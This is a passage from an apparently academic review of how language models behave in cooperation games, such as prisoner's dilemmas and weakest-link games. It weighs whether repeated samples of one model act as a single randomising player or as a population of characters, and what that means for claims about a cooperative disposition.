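| Pair | Any answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

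The models responded to the incentives, agreeing more often when agreement was rewarded than when it wasn't. Their written reasoning often mentioned choosing something obscure, but an obscure answer doesn't help a model differ from its copy if the copy's reasoning leads to the same answer.

People can differ without randomising, because one thinks of her home town and another of a city he visited. Two copies of a model with the same prompt have no such differences in background, so only randomness can separate them. The earlier experiments suggest that it is hard to get enough randomness from a model. Asking a model to write a long list of valid answers and then pick one at random reduced its agreement with itself to 12%, still three times the human rate. Raising the temperature to the maximum allowed lowered agreement only slightly, and the change wasn't statistically significant.

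Ballestero and colleagues then gave 14 of the models 50 personas with the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of the human participants. The models' answers moved closer to people's, but when the task was to differ, they still gave matching answers significantly more often than people did. Demographic details evidently aren't enough to make a persona's choices distinctive.

Performance varied a lot between models. When copies of the same model were rewarded for differing, those of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and those of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time. Reasoning models did better on average. Using two different models worked better than most changes to a single model, which fits the evidence from word ratings that each model has its own stable characteristics. A researcher who needs more variety might get it by sampling several models, but the result would be a population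 of models, and its mix would reflect which companies built them.

### Richer personas, interviews and base models

Adding detail to personas doesn't by itself seem to make samples vary more, although defenders of simulated populations can argue that the personas in these studies were too thin. Xiao and colleagues' personas had 26 attributes, and the models playing them still behaved too much alike. When the models introduced themselves, they mentioned gender in 89% of texts and country in 86%, but age in 30% and social class in 23%. Extra training to play characters also narrowed the range of personality answers in both model families where Xiao and colleagues could isolate its effect.

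The kind of detail may matter more. Nakajima's one-sentence personas produced a wide spread of cooperation because they included traits such as "competitive", which bear directly on the choice to cooperate. The type vectors that Jackson and colleagues fitted to human players probably worked for a similar reason. But this supports treating samples as a population only when the experimenter explicitly specifies different players.

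A more ambitious way to supply the missing detail is to prompt the model with a long interview of a real person instead of a list of attributes. Nakajima cites work by Park and colleagues (2024) as showing that this can substantially outperform short descriptions. This makes sense because an interview contains the experiences and opinions that make one person's choices differ from another's. Each simulated participant also has a real counterpart, so a researcher can check whether the two make the same choices.

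A model that matches people on some choices may not match them on others. Jessica Hullman argues in *Validating language models as study participants* that researchers often show that a model reproduces a few human results and then assume it will reproduce related ones. Even small errors can distort a conclusion if they are larger for some kinds of people than for others. She prefers methods that collect human answers to some of the same questions and use them to correct the simulated answers. In demonstrations so far, these methods have increased the effective sample size by at most about 15%, even when simulated participants greatly outnumbered human ones.

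There is also evidence that models can be useful without simulating varied individuals. Nakajima describes a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) in which models forecast 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects, although they were too large on average. Such forecasts don't require a simulated person behind each answer, because they predict only how an average will change.

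Base models, which Shanahan and colleagues were describing, may be more varied than assistants, and this is the reply that best fits the population reading. In Murthy and colleagues' comparison, models trained on human or AI preferences were generally less diverse than their counterparts without this training.

However, in four of the five pairs, the counterpart had already been trained to follow instructions. Only one pair included a true base model, Llama 2. Because of the weakness in the diversity score, a model without preference training might also score higher just by answering more erratically. None of the less-trained models reached human diversity, so preference training can't fully explain the gap, at least for models of this size.

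Xiao and colleagues left base models out because they don't reliably follow an instruction to play a persona. If one failed to produce different characters, nobody could tell whether it lacked variety or had ignored the prompt. A researcher could avoid this by giving the base model a transcript of several games that a participant had already played and having it write the next move. If the model cooperated more when continuing the transcripts of generous participants than those of selfish ones, by about the same margin as in people, the characters would differ in a way that matters for cooperation. Sampling several continuations of each transcript would show how much of the variation was chance.

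## What the choice changes in claims about a cooperative disposition

The sentence "this model cooperates 60% of the time" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | What the researcher has to vary | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model cooperates with probability 0.6 under one prompt | Nothing, because she repeats one configuration in fresh conversations | The share of cooperative choices, which 1,000 draws fix to within about 3 points |
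| It cooperates 60% of the time on average over wordings | The wording, with a few draws for each | Cooperation rates under many wordings |
| 60% of its characters are cooperative | The game, within each conversation | Early choices that predict later ones among conversations with the same prompt |
| It has a cooperative trait | The game and the model | Models that cooperate more than others in one game also do so in other games |

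A one-shot experiment with one prompt supports only the claim about that prompt. It can't support a claim about characters, because each conversation contains only one choice, so there is no way to test whether one choice predicts another in the same conversation.

A model that cooperates in 60% of prisoner's dilemmas might give away 20% of the money in a dictator game, and neither figure can be used to predict the other. A claim about a cooperative trait therefore can't rest on the 60% figure, but the model's rank among other models can carry over from one game to the other.

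### The same rate in repeated play

When players meet repeatedly, their earnings depend on whether a cooperation rate is a probability or a share of characters. Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. At one extreme, a coin-flipper cooperates with probability 0.6, independently in each round. At the other, a fixed-type model produces a character who always cooperates for 60% of matches and a character who always defects for the other 40%.

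When two copies of the coin-flipper meet, both cooperate in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds, and this holds in every match. When two copies of the fixed-type model meet, both cooperate throughout 36% of matches and never in the rest. Average earnings per round are the same in both cases:

0.36 × 3 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.16 × 1 = 2.44

A player's total over ten rounds averages 24.4 points in both cases, but the standard deviation is about 6 points with coin-flippers and about 19 with fixed types. A fixed-type player has a 24% chance of cooperating with a defector for the whole match and scoring zero, while a coin-flipper's chance of scoring zero is less than one in a million.

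Average earnings differ too if the partner reacts to earlier moves. The table gives points per round in the long run.

| Partner | Coin-flipper | Fixed types, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Always defects | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Copy of the same model | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Tit for tat | 2.44 | 2.20 |
| Grim trigger | 0.40 | 2.20 |

Against tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, a coin-flipper often defects while its partner is still cooperating and collects 5. A character who always defects collects 5 only once and then earns 1 per round. If the cooperation rate is p, the coin-flipper earns 1 + 3p − p² per round and the fixed types earn 1 + 2p on average, so the difference is

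(1 + 3p − p²) − (1 + 2p) = p(1 − p)

This is also the variance of a single choice. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always cooperates or always defects.

The coin-flipper does far worse against grim trigger, which defects in every round after its opponent's first defection. The coin-flipper usually defects within a few rounds, and from then on it earns nothing whenever it cooperates. Over ten rounds it would total about 12 points, compared with an average of about 24 for the fixed types.

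A firm negotiating with such a model would want to know whether its partner has a fixed type or randomizes each move independently. If types are fixed, one defection identifies a bad partner, and the firm can leave. But if the model randomizes, its first move doesn't help predict its second, so the firm gains nothing by leaving after a defection and starting again.

### Models with the same average and different play

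Real models fall between these extremes. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much two models with similar averages can differ. Five commercial models each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, with penalties as payoffs, and one sentence told each player that it was cooperative or selfish. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten constants, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran each combination in five languages, for a total of 2,000 games per model.

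Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 41.5% of its moves and Qwen3 235B in 43.5%, so they would rank next to each other by cooperation rate. But Haiku made the same choice in all ten rounds in only 8.6% of its records, compared with 60.4% for Qwen and 59.8% for Grok 4.20. Han and colleagues describe Haiku as a mixed-policy player, and Qwen and Grok as models that switch between full cooperation and full defection.

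They compare these shares with 18%, the share expected if every number of cooperative rounds from 0 to 10 were equally likely. A player that flips a weighted coin each round is a more useful comparison. If it cooperated 41.5% or 43.5% of the time on average, it would make ten identical choices in less than 0.5% of games, so even Haiku is much more consistent than such a player.

The figures for Qwen pool games played under different persona prompts, so they don't show that sampling alone gives it two types of character. Qwen cooperated in 7.2% of moves when told that it was cooperative and in 79.8% when told that it was selfish. Han and colleagues suspect that the game's story caused this reversal, since cooperating in it could mean helping the police. A player that cooperated at random with probability 0.072 in each round would defect in all ten rounds of 47% of games, and one with probability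 0.798 would cooperate in all ten rounds of about 10%. An equal mix of the two would therefore make ten identical choices in about 29% of games, nearly half of Qwen's rate, without any lasting character beyond the persona sentence.

Differences between languages and payoff scales probably explain some of the rest. A habit of repetition may also explain some of it, because in all five models a player's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. A researcher could find out what sampling contributes by comparing the ten games that share a language, a payoff scale and a pair of personas.

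Pooling across models also hides how individual models respond to the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes the units but not the game, since whichever action earned more still does. Yet Grok's cooperation rate was 27.4% at the smallest multiplier and 91.0% at a multiplier of 2. Other models moved in other directions, and six of the ten pairs of models had negatively correlated rates across scales. The average across all five models therefore varied by only 15 points, while individual models varied by 25 points on average. When Han and colleagues left Grok out, scale had no significant effect common to the other four (p = 0.33), even though each of them still responded to it.

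The scale also changed the personas' effect. With penalties no larger than 1, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 46 percentage points less often under the cooperative persona than under the selfish one, but with larger penalties it cooperated 22 points more often. In a population built from these personas, the share of cooperators would therefore depend on the units of payment.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but asked the player to maximise its reward. These contradictory instructions affect the pooled averages and may explain some of the variation between languages.

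### Differences between models and companies

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 826,990 decisions, but it counts each trial, a complete game, as one observation when calculating confidence intervals. Each model played between 56 and 616 trials of the cooperation games. A model with 56 trials and a rate of 71.5% would have an interval of about 59% to 82%.

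The trials are not all comparable, because the models had different opponents. Nine frontier models, the developers' most capable ones, played only against fixed strategies such as tit for tat, once per combination. The other 16 also played against one another and against themselves. (The published counts don't add up either, with 54,560 trials for the 16 models alone and 51,906 for the whole dataset.)

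The choice of opponents strongly affects how often a reciprocating model cooperates. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest cooperation rate, cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. If it opens by cooperating and then follows those rates for ten rounds in total, it will cooperate about 94% of the time with a partner who always cooperates and about 14% of the time with one who always defects. Its overall cooperation rate of 71.5% therefore depends on how often its opponents cooperated. Much of the variation behind that figure may come from one rule applied to different partners, rather than from randomising or a mixture of characters.

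Differences between opponents can't explain the lowest cooperation rate, however. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 1.0% after its opponent defected, so it would cooperate about 1.5% of the time against almost anyone.

Some differences also hold when the unit of analysis is the model rather than the trial. The nine frontier models faced the same fixed strategies. The four from Anthropic, which makes Claude, cooperated 69.0% to 71.5% of the time, more than any of the five from OpenAI and Google. If the ranking were random, Anthropic's models would take the top four places once in 126 times.

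That is good evidence about those four models. It is weaker evidence that a company's training determines cooperation, because the four are closely related and the group includes only three companies. The comparison reports the provider as the dominant predictor, but cooperation rates also varied widely within each company, from 1.5% to 53.7% at OpenAI and from 8.3% to 56.8% at Google. The reported 33-fold fall across OpenAI's generations, from 50.3% to 1.5%, occurred among its small models. GPT-5.4, a larger and newer model, cooperated 48.4% of the time.

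Treating the wording as the unit is harder, because the experiment randomised the option labels and their order but didn't run its planned alternative cover stories and goals at scale. Suppose rewording shifts a model's rate with a standard deviation of 10 points. A difference between two models measured under one wording then has an extra standard error of about 14 points. A 70-point gap would still be convincing, but a 15-point gap could easily come from the wording. With the standard deviation of 35 points from the earlier worked example, even 70 points would be less than one and a half standard errors. Nakajima's paraphrase took GPT-4.1 from 0 to 37 cooperative choices in 40, so shifts that large do occur.

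The study's other games give some evidence of a narrow cooperative trait. GPT-5 Nano also had the lowest score for trusting a partner with money, 0.03, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest, 0.66. But cooperation didn't carry over to bargaining, where models that cooperated about 70% of the time demanded as large a share as the other models.

### When nearly every choice is the same

When a model almost always makes the same choice, treating it as one player or as a population leads to the same conclusion. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, reports this pattern in four one-shot dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and a small Qwen model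 consistently defected, most often 100% of the time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and less often in the public goods game.

If a model cooperates 1% of the time, its score against tit for tat differs by only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01 points per round, between treating it as one player who flips a coin each round and as a population of fixed types. A researcher can therefore report that the model defects in this game without deciding whether she observed one player or many. She still needs enough draws to know that the rate is low, since 36 defections out of 36 are compatible with a true cooperation rate of up to about 8%.

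Agreement between the readings doesn't make the result a disposition. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which makes defection the correct choice in a one-shot game. The models also cooperated when a mechanism gave them a selfish reason to. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the six models averaged 0.07 in the one-shot games, 0.59 when the games were repeated and 0.80 when players could sign contracts to pay one another for particular actions.

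The experiment also offers a way to study intermediate rates. Instead of choosing an action, each model submitted a probability for every action, and the researchers' software made the draw, because models usually fail at this step when they try to randomise. In some replies, GPT-4o recognised that one action was always better and still submitted a mixture to "stay unpredictable". Such a mixture is a strategy the model selected, though a pointless one in a dilemma where defecting always has the higher payoff.

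The variance of the choices divides into variance within conversations and variance between them, as it did for wordings. If every conversation submits 0.5, all the variance lies within conversations, as would be expected if the model is one player. If half the conversations submit 1 and half submit 0, all the variance lies between them. That split could come from a population of characters or from one player whose reasoning reaches different conclusions in different conversations. The sampled choices alone can't distinguish the split from every conversation submitting 0.5, so researchers who use this format should also publish the submitted probabilities.

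GPT-4o's cooperation rate of about half is also well below the 95 in 100 that Li and Shirado recorded for it in their one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The two experiments used different instructions, payoffs and answer formats, so neither rate can be attributed to GPT-4o alone.

### Predicting teamwork from games

A claim about a trait can avoid the dispute over whether a model is one player or a population, because it needs only one average per model. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested whether such averages predict anything outside games. They had 41 open-weight models play six games, with two groups of five players, five rounds and 50 simulations per model. They then averaged each model's behaviour in each game and called the six averages its cooperative profile.

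In the weakest-link game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10. Each player earns twice the lowest effort anyone chooses, minus her own. In another game, players draw on a shared pool to improve their own work. The quality levels of the group members' work are multiplied together, so one poor contribution can ruin the group's output.

Kumar and colleagues then had four small teams of agents, built from the same models, analyse a dataset in sequence and write a scientific report under a shared budget. The dataset had known answers, so the researchers could check the reports' accuracy. Models that had coordinated well in the games and invested in team production, instead of playing greedily, wrote reports that were more accurate, more complete and of higher quality. These associations held after the researchers controlled for other factors, and they conclude that a cooperative disposition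 isn't just general ability.

This is the best evidence so far for a trait in a practical sense, and it holds whether each model is one player or a population. In both cases the profile describes the model as a whole, by averaging either one player's behaviour or the behaviour of many characters.

Kumar and colleagues also allowed for noise in the averages. Sampling noise in a predictor makes its relationship to the outcome look weaker than it is, by the factor

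V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the models' true averages and E is the variance of the noise. More simulations per model reduce E. They can't increase the number of models, and the 41 models come from only twelve families. If the correlation between models of one family were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 19 independent ones.

It is less clear that the trait is cooperativeness in the sense of the prisoner's dilemma. In the weakest-link game, high effort is the best reply to high effort, so a player needs to expect others to try hard but has no temptation to exploit them. Play also depended heavily on the game. Models came close to the social optimum in 64% of weakest-link simulations, but in only 2.4% of public goods games and 0.5% of games with a shared resource. A profile can therefore rank models for teamwork without predicting how often they will cooperate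 in a new situation.

Averages also leave out the variation in a model's choices, which the readings interpret differently. Suppose two models have an average effort of 6 in the weakest-link game, played in groups of ten. One always chooses 6, so the lowest effort in its group is 6. The other chooses 10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so all ten players choose 10 only 0.6% of the time, and otherwise the lowest effort is 0. A profile that included this variation might therefore predict teamwork better.

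### Many copies of one model

In these experiments, one model usually filled every seat in a team. Firms do something similar when they run thousands of copies of a model. If the copies' choices have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the design effect means that they are never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent choices, however many copies there are. That is ten if ρ is 0.1 and two if ρ is 0.5. Firms might therefore be wrong to expect the copies' errors to average out as the errors of a large staff partly do.

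The copies' draws are still independent once the prompt is fixed, but a situation tends to affect all the copies in the same way.

The model that cooperates about 88% of the time under 12 wordings and about 18% under eight others averages 60%. If a customer sends out a new contract template that amounts to one of these wordings, and 10,000 copies of the model have to respond to it, either about 88% or about 18% of them will cooperate, depending on the wording. If 10,000 people instead each cooperated independently with probability 0.6, the share cooperating would almost always be within about a percentage point of 60%.

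Grok's response to payoff scale suggests how large such a shift could be. If 1,000 copies cooperated at the average rates that Han and colleagues measured, about 274 would cooperate at the smallest scale and about 910 at a multiplier of 2. Random variation between copies would move either number by only about 30. A model update can likewise change every copy's behaviour on the same day, which we would not expect of a human sales force.

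Shared biases also affect the results when copies play each other. The next table uses the same 20 wordings and assumes that both copies in a one-shot game read the same wording.

| Outcome | Independent players | Copies with the same wording |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 36% | 48% |
| One exploits the other | 48% | 24% |
| Both defect | 16% | 28% |

Exploitation is half as common as it would be with independent players, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both more common. Copies that cooperate earn 2.4 points on average and copies that defect earn 2.2, whereas independent players would earn 1.8 and 3.4. A copy still earns more by defecting under any one wording. Cooperators do better on average only because they more often get wordings under which their partners cooperate too.

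A player might still use the correlation as a reason to cooperate. If she believes her partner will make the same choice as her with probability m, cooperating earns 3m and defecting earns m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is rational when she can't influence her partner's choice. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* lists a preprint on language models whose title states that signals of similarity can induce cooperation.

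Correlation between copies is more clearly a danger when they play against outsiders. Foster's opponents gained by predicting a model's choices, and an opponent who learns to exploit one copy can exploit all of them the same way.

How strongly deployed copies are correlated is still unknown, because customers' messages vary more than the prompts in game experiments. If the shared errors come from wording, a firm can reduce them by giving its copies different prompts. With ten wordings drawn at random from those in the example, the standard deviation of the overall cooperation rate would fall from about 35 points to 11. If the errors come from the weights, only a different model will help. Han and colleagues found that some models cooperated more and others less as the payoff scale changed, so a firm using several models would see some of these changes cancel out. Averaging across the five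 models hid each one's behavior from researchers, but a firm that divided its work among them would have seen its cooperation rate vary by 15 points across the scales, compared with 64 points if it had relied on Grok alone.
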